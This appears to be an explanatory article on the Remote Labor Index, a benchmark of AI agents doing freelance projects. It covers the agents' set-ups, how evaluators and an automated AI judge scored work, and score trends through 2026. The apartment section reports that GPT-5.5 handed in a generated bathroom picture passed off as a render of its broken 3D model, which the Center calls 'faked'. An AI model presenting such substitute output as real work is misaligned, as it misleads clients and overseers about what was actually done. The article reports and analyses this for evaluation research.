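An AI can do some work much faster than a person, such as writing the code for a dashboard in minutes. Other work, such as rendering video, takes time regardless of who does it. A one-minute animation at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. If the computer needs five seconds to draw each one, rendering the video takes two hours, and correcting a mistake may mean rendering much of it again.

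The spending limit was much looser, at $30 per project. The average deliverable cost $2.34, and no agent reached the limit. Most attempts must have ended because the agent treated the work as finished or ran out of time, so a larger budget alone would have changed very little.

### Whether the first set-up understated the models

Brand and Burnham think the first round of RLI tests probably failed to bring out what the models could do, a problem AI researchers call under-elicitation. They criticise the small amount of relevant software installed and the one-hour limit, which they describe as applying to both OpenHands and the desktop.

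The agents couldn't use some common professional programs. Photoshop, the standard program for editing images, and Fusion 360, a program for designing products in 3D, don't run on Linux. A freelancer asked for a layered Photoshop file would normally use Photoshop, but the agents had to use free alternatives to these programs, such as GIMP and FreeCAD, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

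In OpenHands, the researchers pushed agents so strongly towards the three AI tools that a model that needed a video would usually generate it with Veo. Veo often got written text wrong, so an advertisement could fail because of a misspelt slogan even if the model had planned it well. The score therefore depended partly on Veo, which was the same for every model in OpenHands.

These criticisms are fair, but early evidence suggests the set-up wasn't the main reason for the low scores. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it had installed more software and extended the time limit considerably before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects (3.75%). The models in the first round were older, so better conditions alone would probably not have taken them much beyond nine.

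### The set-up in July 2026

The Center for AI Safety stopped building its own scaffolds when it tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It ran GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and the two Claude models in Claude Code, the coding agents that their developers already sold. It also added a tool for operating a desktop, so the models could use graphical programs as well as type commands.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
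|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default on the desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs | More than 30 professional applications |
| Graphics processor | None mentioned | One Nvidia A100 when needed |
| Review before handing in | Left to the agent | A second agent criticises the work |

A graphics processor is a chip that does many calculations at once, which greatly speeds up 3D rendering and video work. The graphics processor and the longer time limit together removed most of the difficulty with animations. By the log-normal estimate, the professionals took less than 24 hours on about 70% of the projects.

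The new software included Blender for 3D work, Inkscape for vector drawings, Kdenlive for video, Audacity for sound and MuseScore for sheet music. However, the computers still ran Linux, and the programs the Center names, such as GIMP and FreeCAD, are all free. The additions therefore addressed the complaint about the amount of software but not the one about Photoshop and Fusion 360.

A second agent, the critic, may have mattered more than the software. The Center added it because it had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely looked at it critically. The critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic had no more objections or the money ran out.

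This gave agents a reason to keep spending. In 2025 they had typically stopped with over 90% of the budget left. In 2026 the Center had to set limits high enough to keep too many projects from reaching them, so spending probably rose by much more than the limits did. Fable 5 got a higher limit because Anthropic charges more for each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill. The models therefore had similar opportunities to finish, but at different costs, and the Center has not yet published how scores change with spending.

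According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 when its evaluation had covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The Center first published a score of 16.1%, which matches 35 passes out of 218, and later changed it to 15.8%, or 38 out of 240. Both figures therefore appear in articles about the test.

### How evaluators judged a deliverable

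The evaluators were trained workers and experts in the relevant subjects. They began by reading the brief and looking through the professional's work to learn what a successful result looked like. Then they examined the AI's files, gave the work one of three scores and wrote down their reasons:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is significantly worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
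2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

Both 2 and 3 count as passes. The researchers keep them separate to help calculate the ratings they use to compare agents. They say the difference may also become informative once AI systems come close to matching professionals.

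Evaluators decided by majority whether each deliverable passed. Mazeika and colleagues describe three independent evaluations per deliverable in the main text, but two or three in the appendix. Both may be true in practice, because once two evaluators agree, a third can't change the result.

Evaluators had up to 20 minutes for each evaluation and took 11.4 on average. They could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, such as an empty video file. With two or three evaluations per project, judging one agent on all 240 projects takes about 91 to 137 hours. Scale Labs acknowledges that this makes it hard to test new agents often.

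Good work takes longer to judge than bad work. The apartment project has at least 25 files, so someone who checked them all in 20 minutes would have less than 50 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice that the main drawing is missing, but hardly enough to notice that the installation plan shows the toilet in a different place. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as AI work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Brand and Burnham note that the RLI team hasn't stated how many people judged each deliverable in the later tests.

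### The reasonable client

Evaluators had to take a reasonable client's point of view and follow a rule called the "zone of acceptable error", which they learned from training videos and documents. If the professional's work had small flaws or lacked something unimportant, evaluators had to forgive similar faults in the AI's work. For example, if a freelancer's voice-over was slightly uneven, evaluators were not supposed to reject an AI's version for the same reason.

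Brand and Burnham doubt that evaluators can easily think like a paying customer instead of judging by appearances. They add that the RLI's published method has only one sentence about taking the client's point of view. They overlook the appendix, which describes the evaluators' training, but their doubt is reasonable because none of the evaluators was buying anything.

The standard also doesn't account for price. A small business might accept a plain logo for $3 when a better one costs $200. On the RLI, the $3 logo fails if it is clearly worse than the professional's. The automation rate therefore measures how often AI matches the work clients paid for, and could leave out cases where clients would choose worse work because it was cheaper.

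Evaluators also know which version came from the AI, because they see the professional's work as the reference and the AI's as the alternative. Their training covered typical AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in pictures. This makes them better at finding real faults, but it could make them stricter with the AI's work than with a stranger's.

### Why the researchers dropped checklists

The researchers first tried judging each project with a detailed checklist. This worked badly for design and other work where quality is hard to specify, because a deliverable could meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish.

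A checklist for the Halloween advertisements could ask whether each one shows the dishes, the discount and the coupon code. An advertisement could show all three and still have ugly lettering and a dish cut off at the edge, and no restaurant or recipe site would want to publish it. Adding "looks professional" to the checklist would require the same overall judgment that the checklist was supposed to replace.

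APEX-Agents uses checklists to test banking, consulting and legal tasks. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the items are mostly facts that a grader can verify. A checklist also shows exactly where the work fell short. The RLI's evaluators instead give written reasons, which the researchers later sorted into common types of failure.

### What 94.4% agreement means

The researchers revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random sample of projects. With the final instructions, the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

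That sounds very reliable, but high agreement is easy when nearly everything fails. Two people who both failed every deliverable without opening it would agree 100% of the time. Even if they each passed 2.5% of the work at random, they would still agree on about 95% of it. The calculation adds the chance that both pass the work to the chance that both fail it:

chance agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Here *p* is the share of work that each person passes. As that share rises, chance produces much less agreement:

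| Share passed | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 2.5%, the best agent in October 2025 | 95% |
| 15.8%, Fable 5 in July 2026 | 73% |
| 41.3%, Fable 5.2 in November 2026 | 52% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the last score, which comes from Anthropic's own comparison of models. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement in 2025 was weak evidence that they were applying the same standard, but it would be strong evidence if they still agreed as often on work of the quality that score reflects.

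If evaluators disagreed 5.6% of the time, they must have given different scores to at least about 5.6% of deliverables. Even the best agent passed only 2.5% of its projects, so disputed deliverables were more common than successful ones. The result for a promising piece of work could easily depend on who judged it.

Most of the failed work had obvious faults, so the evaluators didn't have to guess, and any two sensible people would have rejected it. But we can infer little from the agreement figure about how consistently the evaluators would judge work that was nearly good enough.

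### Checking for wrong results

Mazeika and colleagues could recheck every pass because there were so few, but only a sample of the failures. Two of them looked at one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. They concluded with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors was no higher than 5.8%.

That limit comes from the chance of drawing 50 correct results in a row. If 5.8% of the results were wrong, that chance would be 0.942 to the 50th power, or about 5%. With a higher error rate, it would be even lower.

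An error rate of 5.8% would be large compared with these scores. Manus failed 234 projects. If evaluators had been wrong about 5.8% of them, it would have completed about 14 more, and its automation rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The check found no errors, so the true automation rate was probably much closer to 2.5%, but 50 projects are too few to rule out a much higher one. The authors were also checking evaluations from their own study, and an outside expert might have disagreed with them on some projects.

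Any mistakes that remained would mostly have lowered the scores, since the researchers reviewed all the passes but only some of the failures.

### Comparing agents with each other

When almost every project fails, the automation rate doesn't show whether an agent nearly succeeded or handed in an empty folder. The researchers therefore also compared the agents directly, using Elo, a rating system best known from chess.

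Evaluators saw two agents' versions of the same project beside the professional's. They chose which version was closer to being acceptable and which was better overall, with ties allowed. The choice on acceptability decided the comparison unless both agents had succeeded, in which case the choice on overall quality did. Evaluators compared each pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25, and took an average of 17.4 minutes per comparison.

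The researchers turned these results into ratings and set the human professionals at 1,000. The difference between two ratings gives the odds that evaluators will prefer the higher-rated one:

odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

Manus had the highest rating of the AI agents, 509, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 411. With a 98-point difference, evaluators should prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64% of the time. ChatGPT agent completed fewer projects than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a higher rating, 454 to 441, apparently because its failures were closer to being acceptable.

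The ratings are less useful for comparing agents with people. By the same formula, Manus should match or beat the professional on about 5.6% of projects, more than twice its actual automation rate. A single set of ratings has to fit all the comparisons, including the many between agents, and it doesn't fit the human comparison very well.

Evaluators agreed far less often when comparing two agents. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three answers. They preferred opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, compared with about 22% for random choices, so most disagreements were between a preference and a tie. These results are better evidence that evaluators could recognise quality than the 94.4% figure, because random choices would have produced much less agreement.

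### The test of an automated judge

Human judging is slow and expensive, so in 2026 the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to try to replace it. The judge was an agent that opened the professional's and the AI's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The Center set the judge's passing threshold using four earlier agents: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of these agents' work, so the Center chose a threshold at which the judge would pass about the same share. It then used that threshold for two newer models.

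| Agents | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, this means the judge passed about 43 projects, whereas people had passed 15. Other reasonable thresholds produced similar errors, so the Center couldn't fix the problem by making the judge slightly stricter.

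The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But this covers only a handful of models, and the judge understated the gap between the two newest. It put Opus 4.8 about two projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while people had put it five ahead. An AI judge could help a developer see whether a new model is much better than an old one, but it can't yet measure how many projects the model completes.

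The way the Center set the threshold may explain part of the error. The older agents often handed in work with obvious faults, and a judge could match the human pass rate just by rejecting that work. Newer agents make fewer obvious mistakes, so the judge also has to find the subtle ones. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked fine by itself. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice that the picture didn't come from it.

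The Center argues that current agents are worst at operating professional software in this way, so an AI judge has much the same weaknesses as the agents it judges. Results from OSWorld 2.0, a test of long tasks on a desktop computer, support this. The best set-up, which used Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*).

AI judges may do better on work made up of text and numbers. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of benchmarks for workplace AI, describes a banking test whose judge can run code to check spreadsheet formulas. In another test, an AI judge agreed with experts more often when it judged each checklist item separately than when it gave one overall judgment, so checklists may suit AI judges even though they didn't suit the RLI's human evaluators. The survey still treats expert judgment as the standard for open-ended professional work, and uses the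 RLI as its example.

The judge's weakness also limits the critic agent in the newer set-up, because the critic is an AI that has to open the same files and find the same faults. Even with the critic, GPT-5.5 handed in the bathroom picture with a malformed 3D model. Either the critic missed the problem, or the agents couldn't fix it before the budget ran out.

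## Which projects the AI agents completed and which they failed

In October 2025, each AI agent completed between two and six of the 240 projects. The successes were mostly audio edits, advertising images, logos, reports and simple interactive charts. The published list of successes contains no animation, architecture or 3D modelling. In July 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 38 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published a completion rate of 41.3% for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects.

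### The October 2025 scores as numbers of projects

Mazeika and colleagues give the automation rates to one decimal place, which is precise enough to work out how many projects each rate represents. The rates must be out of 240 projects, like the later scores, rather than the 230 private ones, because four of the six don't correspond to a whole number of projects out of 230.

| Agent | Published rate | Projects completed | As a share of 240 | As a share of 230 |
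|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 2.50% | 2.61% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 2.08% | 2.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 2.08% | 2.17% |
| GPT-5, typing commands | 1.7% | 4 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 1.25% | 1.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 0.83% | 0.87% |

The counts are too small to show reliably which agent was best. Manus completed only one more project than Grok 4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so if evaluators had rejected one of the projects they accepted from Manus, all three would have tied for first.

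Even the gap between first and last place could be chance. Manus completed six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. They attempted the same projects, so only those that one agent completed and the other failed help to compare them. If their successes didn't overlap, there were eight such projects, and eight tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as six to two 29% of the time. If Manus also completed both of Gemini's projects, there were only four, all completed by Manus, and four tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time. The Elo ratings, which also count near misses, are a better basis for ranking these agents.

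The low overall success rate is much more certain. If the 240 projects were a random sample from a large pool of similar work, six successes would put Manus's rate for the whole pool between about 1% and 5%. Counting both versions of GPT-5, the agents produced 27 acceptable deliverables, so at least 213 of the 240 projects had no acceptable AI deliverable.

### The projects they completed

Mazeika and colleagues list several small audio jobs among the successes, including the retro game sound effects, the vocal separation and the voice-overs with music. Software can do most of each job. Old video games used short, simple tones that a few lines of code can generate. Free programs separate vocals, and a single command can join audio files. The agent has to choose the right tool and run it, and the first result may be good enough.

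In the image work, which included logos and advertisements, an image generator produced most of what the client wanted. One example is the set of Halloween advertisements that Manus completed.

The other projects that agents completed mostly involved text and code. Agents wrote acceptable reports, collected data from websites and built interactive charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a web visualisation that required only code. Mazeika and colleagues consider such jobs well within current agents' abilities, but add that they are a small share of remote work.

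Agents sometimes succeeded at these kinds of work, but the paper gives no success rate for any of them. Audio is one of the seven largest categories, and no agent completed more than six projects in total, so even the best agent probably failed most of the audio projects. Agents also made mistakes on work that suited them. For example, their World Happiness dashboards were missing data.

### Four kinds of failure

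To find out why the other deliverables failed, the researchers grouped the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations, perhaps a tenth of those they had collected, and gave each deliverable one or more labels.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A child-like drawing made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
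| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes between 3D views |

Poor quality covers a wide range of work. Some voice-overs sounded robotic, and some web games worked but had amateurish graphics.

The eight-second video probably reflects a limit of the tools. Veo 3, the video generator that the researchers supplied in OpenHands, makes clips of about eight seconds. To make an eight-minute video, an agent would have had to generate about 60 clips, keep the characters and style the same throughout, and join the clips. An agent that called the generator once and submitted the result would have delivered a video of about eight seconds.

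The shares add up to 113.7%, so most deliverables received only one label. The labels probably undercount the problems, because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. An evaluator who opens an 8-second video, for example, has little reason to criticise the lettering too. A longer video from the same agent might have failed for poor quality instead.

Mazeika and colleagues also show failed attempts at two projects described earlier, the earbuds animations by GPT-5 and the tree-care advertisement by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a still from the advertisement, the words "Personalized Care Plan" appear to be garbled, a typical fault of AI-generated video at the time.

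Missing and corrupted files are the easiest problems to catch. A short program can check whether every requested file exists, whether it opens and how long a video runs. Based on the shares in the table, such checks could have found a problem in up to about half of the deliverables. They can't detect an ugly drawing or a voice that sounds wrong.

### Checking work by eye and ear

According to Mazeika and colleagues, many projects failed because the agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking the result requires looking at it, listening to it or operating it.

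*Remote Labor Index: Measuring AI Automation of Remote Work* connects these results to earlier work by Hendrycks and others, who divided the abilities of language models into separate skills, such as world knowledge, memory and audiovisual ability. On this view, agents completed projects that mainly required text processing or image creation because models were already good at those, and failed projects that required sight, hearing and interaction together.

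The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because evaluators described faults in the finished files, which don't show how the faults arose. For example, some agents drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. They may never have compared the two drawings, or they may have misread the sketch at the start and would have misread it again when checking.

GPT-5 did no better on Scale AI's desktop, where it could take screenshots, than when it typed commands, which suggests that being able to see the work wasn't enough. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't yet take full advantage of a desktop.

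Models have since become much better at operating software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released later in 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also writes that the new model can build a website and then test whether all its features work. These improvements should help with web development and games. They are weaker evidence about design, because an agent can operate a 3D program competently and still fail to notice that a ring looks cheap.

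### The same projects in 2026

The best score rose slowly at first. Manus 1.5 completed six projects, as many as the original Manus. Manus 1.6 Max completed seven, Claude Opus 4.5 nine, and Claude Opus 4.6 ten. The three models that the Center for AI Safety added in July 2026 each completed more than ten.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
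| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The score for GPT-5.2 is from its "medium" setting. With the default setting it completed five projects, according to Scale Labs.

The best completion rate grew more than sixfold from the 2.5% of October 2025, though the Center describes the rise as more than fourfold in under eight months. Fable 5 completed 3.8 times as many projects as the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6.

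The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the bottom, behind much older systems, and takes this as a sign that progress doesn't follow release dates closely. Gemini 3 Pro completed one more project than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a difference of one project could easily be luck.

Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two models completed none of the same projects, which is the least favourable case for Fable 5, coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than 3% of the time. The five-project gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is much less certain.

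### Why Fable 5 has two scores

Clark and *AISN #76*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, report the early score of 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects.

Fable 5 has no result for 22 projects because Anthropic suspended access to the model. Three days after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, the US government barred people who weren't US citizens from using it, because of concerns about its ability to find security flaws in software. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

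Fable 5's completion rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest, if it had failed all 22 missing projects, and 23.8% if it had completed them all. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so there was no reason to expect either extreme.

The final score of 15.8% implies that Fable 5 completed three of the 22 projects, or 14%, about the same rate as on the rest.

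### How much of the gain came from the models

The scaffolds improved along with the models, so the rise from six projects to 38 can't be attributed to better models alone. To separate the effects, the researchers would have to run an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the new set-up. The Center for AI Safety reports that adding a critic agent improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

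Comparisons within the July results are more informative. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, with the same software and the same 24-hour limit, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects, a difference of 18. The main difference in test conditions was Fable 5's larger budget. Most attempts were likely to finish within either budget, so the gap seems to be due mostly to the model, and the extra money probably explains only a small part of it.

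Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 in a different scaffold with a critic. Either the new model or the new setup could account for much of the difference.

### The result from November 2026

Hinchcliffe reports the newest score, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's comparison of models. The score came four months after the July results and is about two and a half times Fable 5's rate. The newest scores in Scale Labs' public table are for the three models from July.

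The new figure is less certain than the earlier ones because it comes from the model's developer. A company chooses which results to publish, and a different scaffold, budget or group of evaluators could change the score. But even if Fable 5.2's true completion rate under the July conditions were only 30%, it would have completed 72 projects, nearly twice as many as Fable 5.

A rate of 41.3% could also be either 99 of the 240 projects or 95 of the 230 private ones, so the published figure doesn't show whether the public projects still count.

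Fable 5.2 did worse in a test with a different standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's result on the RLI, because the RLI mainly covers design and media, where a client may accept a logo that isn't exceptional.

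### The ring, the advertisement and the apartment

The Center for AI Safety published pictures of the work GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced for three of the projects. None of the results was fully professional, but they showed what had changed since 2025.

Fable 5's engagement ring was far better than the AI versions from 2025, which had obvious faults. Its main weakness was its simple rounded prongs, a fault that takes some knowledge of the jewellery trade to recognise.

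The tree-care advertisement improved more evenly. The Center found that newer models made the animation smoother and matched it more closely to the voice-over. It published three stills from each version, showing the introduction, a consultation with a customer and a passage about safety. Stills can't show the timing, so readers have to rely on the Center's description.

In the apartment project, the floor plans became more accurate and the 3D models more detailed, and Fable 5 did best on both. GPT-5.5 submitted a picture of the bathroom that it had generated instead of a render (an image that a 3D program calculates from a model). Its actual 3D model was a misshapen set of blocks with no surface materials.

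The Center calls this picture "faked". A render shows what the designer has modelled, so a client who approves it can expect the drawings to match. A generated picture may show a basin where the plan has a door. The client might pay for the design and discover the problem only when a builder opens the 3D file.

The files don't show why GPT-5.5 did this. It may have failed to make a usable render and substituted a picture without disclosing it, or it may have treated any realistic image of a bathroom as meeting the brief.

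According to the Center, a client wouldn't have accepted any of Fable 5's three deliverables as finished work. Its 38 successes were therefore on other projects. The July results don't break them down by type of project, so nobody outside the research team can tell whether Fable 5 completed its first animations and architectural designs or many more of the audio, image and coding jobs that agents could sometimes do in 2025.

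### Longer projects were no harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals and calculated each model's success rate in every group. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the results don't support the common assumption that AI will master short jobs before long ones.

The finding rules out a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses it mainly for software tasks. A simple version assumes that success depends on length in this way:

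odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 15.8% of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, which is odds of about 0.19. If *b* is 1, doubling a project's length halves the odds, and the time horizon is about 2.2 hours, a sensible summary of what the model can do. If *b* is only 0.1, doubling the length lowers the odds by just 7%, and the same success rate gives a time horizon of about two thousandths of a second. If success rises with length, *b* is negative and the time horizon becomes a minimum length for reliable work. The Center therefore kept the automation rate as its main measure.

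The Center accepts that in coding, longer tasks are harder for AI. This is likely because a longer task usually involves more code and more parts that depend on each other. With each additional step, a person or an AI has another chance to make a mistake that breaks the program.

Professionals in design and media spend many of their hours on careful manual work, such as drawing shapes, placing furniture or adjusting surfaces. Software can do some of this almost instantly. The Center gives digital art as an example of work that takes a person hours and a current model minutes. Yet AI still can't do some jobs that take a person much less time, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it.

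In February 2026, Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores of 2025 to the long hours the projects took people and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. They expected the RLI to take longer to solve than GDPval or APEX-Agents. The explanation based on AI's weakness with media still looks sound, but the July results give little support to the one based on project length.

Fable 5 completed only 38 projects, and about one in six projects has no recorded time. That leaves roughly 32 successes to divide among the groups, too few to rule out a moderate decline. Many of the recorded times are also estimates from memory, and errors in them would make any real relationship look weaker.

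Length could still matter within a single kind of work. A five-minute animation may well be harder for an agent than a ten-second one, even if both are harder than a long coding job. The Center's chart combines all kinds of work, so the effect of length might not show up there if the longest projects include a lot of work that suits AI.
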